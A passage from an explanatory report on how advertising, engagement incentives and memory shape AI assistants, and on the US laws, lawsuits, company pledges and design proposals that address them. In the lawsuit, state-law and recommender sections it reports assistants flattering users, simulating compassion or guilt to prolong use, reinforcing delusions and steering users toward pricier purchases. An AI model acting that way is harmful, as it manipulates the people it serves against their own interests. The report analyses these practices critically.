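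Another federal law requires companies to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made canceling difficult. A company might break this law if its assistant argues with users before letting them cancel, especially if they have no other way to cancel.

The FTC also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. eWeek's *FTC Presses Meta, OpenAI, Others on Kids' AI Chatbot Exposure* lists seven companies that had to supply information: OpenAI, Meta, Instagram, Alphabet, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies. The FTC asked how they test their chatbots for risks to children and teenagers and how they earn money from users' interactions. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the inquiry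 itself doesn't restrict what the companies do.

A month later, 36 organizations asked the FTC to investigate and suspend Meta's plan to use AI chats for ads, in EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025). They argued that the plan was unfair and deceptive, and The Record noted that Meta was not asking users to opt in. The groups also cited Meta's existing consent decree with the FTC, according to the Center for Digital Democracy's *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta’s Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data*. The decree could matter because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 but can seek penalties for violating an earlier order. Meta went ahead with the plan despite the groups' objections.

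The FTC has warned about this kind of advertising. A letter from Senator Markey's office cites a 2023 FTC blog post, since deleted, about companies exploiting emotional dependency, for example by making a promotion look like a friend's recommendation. Deleting the post didn't change the law, but companies may reasonably wonder whether the FTC still intends to enforce it against such advertising.

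### State laws on companions and prices

California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. An early version would have required operators to take steps to keep chatbots from encouraging greater use, but legislators removed that requirement.

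New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, applies to systems that simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering earlier interactions to personalize later ones, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. Operators must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human, and must refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. But the law doesn't stop a companion from using what it remembers to persuade someone.

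The law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so OpenAI could argue that it doesn't cover ChatGPT. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) rejects the distinction behind such exemptions, finding that the risks come from the underlying technology and design, whether or not a company markets its chatbot as a companion.

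Washington State passed a law in 2026 that comes closer to banning the message in the example, but only when the user is a minor. From January 2027, companies must take reasonable measures to prevent manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship, such as having a companion simulate loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a young user wants to leave or delete an account.

New York also regulates personalized pricing. When a business uses someone's personal data to set a price by algorithm, it must display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The law doesn't limit the price, and it wouldn't cover an assistant that steers wealthier users toward a more expensive flight, as models did in experiments, if everyone who books that flight pays the same.

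Federal law could override some of these state rules. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and called for a national framework that would preempt many of them, though not those protecting children. His executive order can't repeal state laws, so companies still have to comply unless Congress or a court intervenes. A Senate committee also advanced a federal chatbot bill in May, *To require artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures* (2026), which would require certain disclosures too.

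### Eight states sue OpenAI

State attorneys general can also use general consumer law against companies that make assistants. On October 14, 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust. The alleged harms include reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violent attacks.

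These allegations center on engagement. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports the states' claim that ChatGPT simulates compassion to gain people's trust and get them to spend more time with it. Neither account mentions memory. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and failing to disclose known risks. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award civil penalties and damages.

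OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls, break reminders and models adapted to users' ages. It also said it would work with states on policies for the whole industry. These measures may help OpenAI defend itself on child safety, but they don't address the allegation that it designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable with adults.

The suits could be expensive for OpenAI even without a law written for chatbots. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta had already agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. The states still have to prove their case. If they win because OpenAI made false statements about safety, the company could comply by changing those statements. A ruling that ChatGPT's agreeable design was unfair would affect the industry much more.

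### What is banned, and what is not

The table shows how current law would probably treat common practices involving adults, except where it mentions minors. It leaves out the EU proposals.

| Practice | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting a paid recommendation as impartial | Banned | Banned as deceptive |
| Exploiting a personal misfortune to stop someone from canceling | Banned by consumer law if it amounts to undue influence, and by the AI Act if significant harm is likely | Possibly unfair, and restricted for minors in Washington from 2027 |
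| Letting people mistake an assistant for a human | Disclosure required | Disclosure required for companions in California and New York |
| Setting a price from someone's profile | Disclosure required | Disclosure required in New York |
| Choosing a labeled ad from the current conversation | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
| Flattering users or prolonging conversations | Usually lawful | Usually lawful, though the states' suits may change this |
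| Remembering preferences to improve answers | Lawful if it complies with the GDPR | Generally lawful |

Regulators can deal most easily with a single message or a missing label. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and encourages the child to come back. None of these messages is necessarily harmful alone, but together they may create dependency over several months. To prove that, a regulator would need the company's records of the whole relationship.

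### Would broader bans stop helpful personalization?

A law broad enough to cover that pattern could also cover an assistant that comforts someone after a bad day. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the US technology think tank ITIF, argues that parental controls account for differences between families better than bans or sweeping restrictions. Memory can also protect people. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening. An assistant that has forgotten this by morning may miss the significance of what the child says next.

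This objection is weak against the AI Act's manipulation bans, because personalization alone doesn't violate them. The Future of Privacy Forum cites the guidelines' example of a lawful music service that detects listeners' moods and recommends suitable songs while limiting depressing ones. The reminder about hiring a running coach would be lawful too.

The objection is stronger against the KIDS Act, because it restricts memory before anyone has shown that a particular use is harmful. The safety exception would let an assistant remember a child's suicidal thoughts, but a 15-year-old with dyslexia who prefers short paragraphs might have to ask for them in every new conversation. Because of the exception, the company may also still keep a record of the child's most sensitive conversations, so the rule would protect privacy less than it first appears to.

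## What could tie profit more closely to users' reflective interests?

A company can obey every rule against manipulation and still earn more from an assistant that its users wish they used less. Companies, researchers and lawyers have proposed several ways to change that. It helps to ask of each which incentive it changes, whether outsiders can check that a company is following it, and who pays for it.

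### Anthropic's promise to do without ads

In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic promised that users won't see sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers won't influence Claude's answers. The main example is a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads can explore stress, habits or a noisy bedroom, depending on what seems most useful, while one that depends on ads also has a reason to look for a possible sale.

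Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward the company when people use its assistant longer and more often, although the most useful conversation may be short. It adds that developers don't fully understand how training goals shape a model's behavior, so advertising goals could have unpredictable effects.

The company had commercial reasons to make this case. It published the promise on February 4, 2026, alongside a multimillion-dollar campaign criticizing OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*. But the publicity also makes the promise harder to break quietly.

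The promise still held in the autumn. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) found no ad-supported plan or sponsored answers in the documents for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. The company's revenue came from subscriptions and metered use of its models.

Keeping the promise has probably cost Anthropic little so far. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year. Matching ChatGPT's holiday peak in ad revenue, $3 billion a year, would add less than 7% to that, and Claude would probably earn less because it has far fewer users. Anthropic may become more tempted to run ads, since Rijo reports that it owes at least $269 billion for computing. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* also suggests that the listing and the company's spending commitments could test its position.

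Anthropic has left itself room to change course, saying only that it would be open about its reasons. It also wants Claude to handle purchases from start to finish, which users, not advertisers, are supposed to initiate. The post doesn't mention sales commissions, which would give Anthropic a reason to favor, for example, a more expensive hotel. Anthropic could remove that incentive by promising to take no commission.

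Outsiders can easily check whether Claude shows ads, and a listed company has to publish accounts. But the promise not to show ads leaves the incentives of a subscription business in place, including one to encourage attachment. Subscribers and business customers pay for the free plan, so its size depends on how much Anthropic chooses to spend on users who bring in no revenue.

### OpenAI's rules for ads

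OpenAI responds that ads fund access for people who would otherwise get less. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) quotes Sarah Friar saying that the company's mission is not "for the benefit of humanity who can pay". This argument is serious, because someone who can't spend $240 a year on ChatGPT Plus may find it worth seeing a few ads to get a better model and more messages.

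On January 16, 2026, before it showed any ads, the company set out five principles in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026):

- **Mission:** ads support wider access to AI.
- **Answers:** ads don't influence what ChatGPT tells people.
- **Privacy:** advertisers don't see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them users' data.
- **Control:** users can turn off personalization, clear the data used for ads, and always have some way to avoid ads.
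- **Long-term value:** OpenAI doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

The last principle addresses the incentive to prolong conversations most directly, but it is the hardest to check. Users can see a label or a privacy setting, but not which measures OpenAI uses to judge a new model. The principle also mentions only time spent, so OpenAI could keep to it while trying to increase the number of days people open the app.

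The option to refuse ads in exchange for fewer free messages changes OpenAI's incentives more. If ads become too intrusive, more people will choose it and OpenAI will lose revenue. But OpenAI also sets the message limit for those users, and could lower it until hardly anyone wants the option. If the company published the limit and the share of free users who accept it, outsiders could judge whether the option was still a real choice.

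OpenAI's rules have already allowed it to use more data for ads than it originally intended. In January, it planned to start with ads based on the current conversation. When the test began on February 9, it was also using past chats and earlier reactions to ads. This broke none of the five principles, since the January post had mentioned personalization and a way to turn it off.

### Do such promises last?

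Zoë Hitzig, who had worked at OpenAI for two years on how to build and price its models, resigned the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained why in a New York Times essay, republished by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made*. Hitzig doesn't consider ads unethical and expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles, but she is concerned about later versions. Once a company depends on ad revenue, each rule that limits the revenue has a visible cost, and managers have a reason to reconsider it every year.

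Her precedent is Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on changes to its policies. Facebook later abolished voting while keeping to the letter of its promise of a vote. In December 2012, about 88% of the roughly 670,000 people who voted on the plan opposed it, but Facebook had made the result binding only if 30% of users voted, which by then meant about 300 million people.

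Google's 2026 exception to its promise not to use Gmail for ads also fits her argument. OpenAI's goal of $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030 adds to the pressure. Battelle (2026), in *First Person Singularities, Epistemic Supply Chains, and Load Bearing Euphemisms*, thinks OpenAI could reach that goal only by exploiting what people reveal about their intentions far more aggressively than today's internet advertising does. Still, OpenAI has kept its most visible rules, such as labeling ads, while expanding to more countries. But ads make up no more than 6% of its revenue, so those rules haven't yet faced the pressure Hitzig has in mind.

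She rejects the choice between ads and an assistant only the rich can afford, and offers three alternatives. The first is a surcharge on businesses that use AI for work people used to do, which would fund free or cheap access for everyone else. American telephone companies already pay into a fund for rural and low-income customers. To replace $3 billion a year in ad revenue, OpenAI would need to add about 6% to the $47 billion it gets from other sources. That looks feasible, but a surcharge large enough to replace $100 billion does not. Businesses could also avoid the surcharge by switching to a competitor, unless a law applied it to every provider.

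Her second alternative keeps ads but gives an independent board binding power over which conversations a company may use for targeting and what it must tell users. The board would include experts and user representatives. She cites German companies, where workers can hold up to half the seats on supervisory boards, and Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on content bind the company. A board like this could inspect records that outsiders can't see. It would be less useful if the company could choose its members or cut its budget.

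The third is a cooperative or trust that holds people's data and has a legal duty to act for them. Hitzig's example is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members store health data and decide case by case whether researchers may use it. An assistant needs data far more often than a medical study does, so members would have to set general rules, such as letting the assistant use memories in answers but never in ads. The cooperative would also need money from its members or from the companies that want access.

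### Designs that limit what the company knows

A company can't sell ads using a detailed profile it doesn't have, so product design can protect users in ways that a promise can't. However, some designs limit only what the assistant uses, not what the company keeps.

| Design | What it changes | Can outsiders check it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only on request | Much smaller profile | Partly, by chatting and then testing what the assistant knows | Users repeat themselves |
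| Separate memories for separate purposes | Less use of private details in the wrong place | Partly, by testing for leaks between them | Users have to sort their conversations |
| Expiry dates | Less old data to exploit | Partly, by asking again after the date | Assistant forgets some useful facts |
| Record of what shaped an answer | Hidden steering becomes riskier for the company | Only if the record is complete | Company reveals more about its system |
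| Memory on the user's device | Company sees only the entries it needs for an answer | Yes, if researchers can inspect the software | Company loses ad data and some of its hold on users |

If assistants saved memories only on request, many users could lose the benefit of having them. In the study by Dash and colleagues, 40 of the 65 people with memories had never asked for one, so they would have had none. An assistant could instead propose each memory for the user to accept or reject, but people may soon accept them all without reading them.

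Expiry dates suit facts with an obvious end, such as the physiotherapist's ban on hills until November, but they are harder to set for a fear of failure. Recording what shaped an answer is technically simpler than it sounds, because the software can log exactly which stored text it gave the model. ChatGPT already shows some of its sources. A complete list wouldn't explain how the model used each entry, but the woman planning a walking holiday could at least see that "avoids hills" was on it.

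Storing memory on a phone doesn't hide all of it from the provider either. Yang and Iqbal point out that a model has to receive a request in readable form to answer it, so the provider sees any memory sent with the request. If the whole model runs on the phone, no data has to leave the device, but the most capable models are too large for that. Device storage would also let users take their memories to a competitor without an import tool, which gives companies a second reason not to offer it.

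Software on users' own devices can alter a message before it is sent, so users don't have to wait for companies to act. Attribution Shield, a tool by Dash and colleagues, predicts which memory ChatGPT would create from a query, warns the user if that memory is sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. The researchers tested two versions on about 36 queries. At least 94% of the rewritten queries revealed less about the user, as rated by GPT-4o. The researchers judged that 87% still produced useful answers with one version and 91% with the other.

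These are good results from a very small test. The answers also changed little when the researchers left out the earlier conversation, which suggests that most of these queries didn't depend much on personal context. The test therefore provides little evidence about the woman with the knee injury, who needs the assistant to know about it.

Yang and Iqbal have a different method for details the user can't leave out. Their program, PromptPET, can keep the true detail and add plausible false ones, then remove the parts of the answer that respond to the false ones. Someone looking for a therapist might also appear to want a dentist and a piano teacher. This approach gave 45% more privacy than removing details or making them vaguer.

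But the tests used single messages, not an account with months of history. A provider might notice that the user mentions the therapist again but never the dentist or the piano teacher. If it didn't notice, the assistant might store the false details and later recommend piano music.

### Measuring what users would endorse

Designs that limit the profile also limit the help an assistant can give. Another approach is to let companies keep using the information but judge the results by asking users later whether they were glad of them.

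A month after a conversation, a company could ask a random sample of users whether the advice helped and whether they would have preferred to spend less time talking to the assistant. The survey needn't cost much. As with renewals, detecting a difference of 2 percentage points between two versions of the assistant would take about 6,000 replies for each version. If one person in 20 replied, the company would have to ask about 240,000 people, or 0.02% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

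YouTube already asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued", according to *On YouTube's recommendation system* by Goodrow (2021), then a vice president of engineering there. Because few viewers respond, a model predicts how the others would have rated the videos.

Experiments with recommendation systems suggest that following people's considered wishes can be good for business, at least when a company charges for its product. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) gave 6,488 people recommendations based either on what they actually preferred or on what they ideally wanted to prefer. People whose recommendations matched their ideal preferences clicked somewhat less but felt better off and thought their time was better spent.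 They also said they would pay more for the service and were more likely to use it again. The experiment was brief, however, and did not track actual payments or return visits.

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and then showed fewer of them. The change worked, but people opened Facebook less often, so the company adopted a weaker version. A company can therefore measure what users value and still decide not to act on it fully because doing so reduces use.

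Relying on stated preferences can also have side effects. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking favored angry political posts that users didn't especially want. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility, but may have shown people more of what they already agreed with. An assistant could similarly drift toward flattery, since someone who enjoyed being told she was right may still be pleased a month later. Praise would have less influence on her answers to questions about outcomes, such as whether she took the job and how it went.

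The industry evidence is mixed but fairly hopeful. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), based on a workshop with experts from companies and universities, concludes that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, and that adding measures of quality and users' survey answers can increase it further. Companies may therefore have some unused opportunities to serve users better and keep more of them.

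Users can also set goals in advance. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) describes an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, some of whom could set daily limits on their own apps. Those with this option cut their use of the apps by about 16% over 12 weeks, without being paid to. If a user tells her assistant in the afternoon that she wants to stop chatting by eleven that night, the company has a much clearer measure of success than the number of messages she sends at midnight. It could track how often it helps people keep such limits.

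These measures change incentives only if decisions or pay depend on them. A company could refuse to release a model that increases regret, or tie managers' bonuses to the survey results. Outsiders couldn't verify the company's own figures, but they could recruit a panel of users and ask them the same questions. The panel would need funding every year, most obviously from regulators or foundations.

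### A legal duty of loyalty

Lawyers have proposed making companies put users first. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin of Yale Law School compares online companies to doctors and lawyers, whose clients depend on them, can't easily judge their work, and tell them things that could be used to hurt them. The law therefore treats these professionals as fiduciaries, who must act in good faith toward their clients. Balkin would give companies that hold personal data a more limited form of these duties. They could still make money from ads but couldn't win people's trust and then use their information against them.

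In *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* (2016), Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain say that a map service shouldn't take money from a pancake restaurant to send drivers past it on the "best" route to the airport. An assistant that recommends a hotel to earn a commission would break the same rule.

Richards and Hartzog (2021) go further in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, proposing to prohibit companies from designing products or using data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Data protection law allows a company to do a great deal once users have consented, but under this duty consent wouldn't excuse disloyal treatment. If a company's tests showed that a chattier version of its assistant increased both renewals and regret, releasing it could be illegal even if every user had accepted the terms.

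A duty like that could also discourage companies from asking users about regret, since the answers might become evidence against them. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring large providers to run surveys on it.

*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, makes the best-known objection to giving technology companies fiduciary duties to their users. Most large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors already owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders. If Facebook earns more by keeping people on the site and targeting ads at them, its directors can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. Khan and Pozen add that the comparison with doctors fails, because doctors don't usually make their living by helping other businesses sell to their patients. They fear that a vague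 duty would leave this business model alone while distracting lawmakers from stronger measures, such as competition law.

Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors' duties to shareholders have never allowed them to break the law. A chemical company can't dump waste in a river even if its shareholders would profit. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to seek profits within that limit. This answers the legal objection well, but the commercial objection remains because a company would still earn more by interpreting "loyalty" as narrowly as the courts allowed.

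Some AI companies are already less bound to put shareholders' interests first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of its directors. These arrangements give Anthropic's board more freedom to turn down ad revenue, but users can't enforce the balancing duty, because Delaware law lets only stockholders with a large enough holding sue over it. OpenAI, whose business has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, sells ads.

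A duty of loyalty that users or regulators could enforce would apply to every provider and cover subscriptions and commissions as well as ads. Courts could demand internal records that researchers never see. Companies would lose whatever they earn from disloyal practices, and might recover some of it by raising prices or shrinking free plans. Even if the duty eliminated ChatGPT's ad revenue, OpenAI would lose little per user today. If it meets its goal for 2030, it would stand to lose more than 30 times as much.
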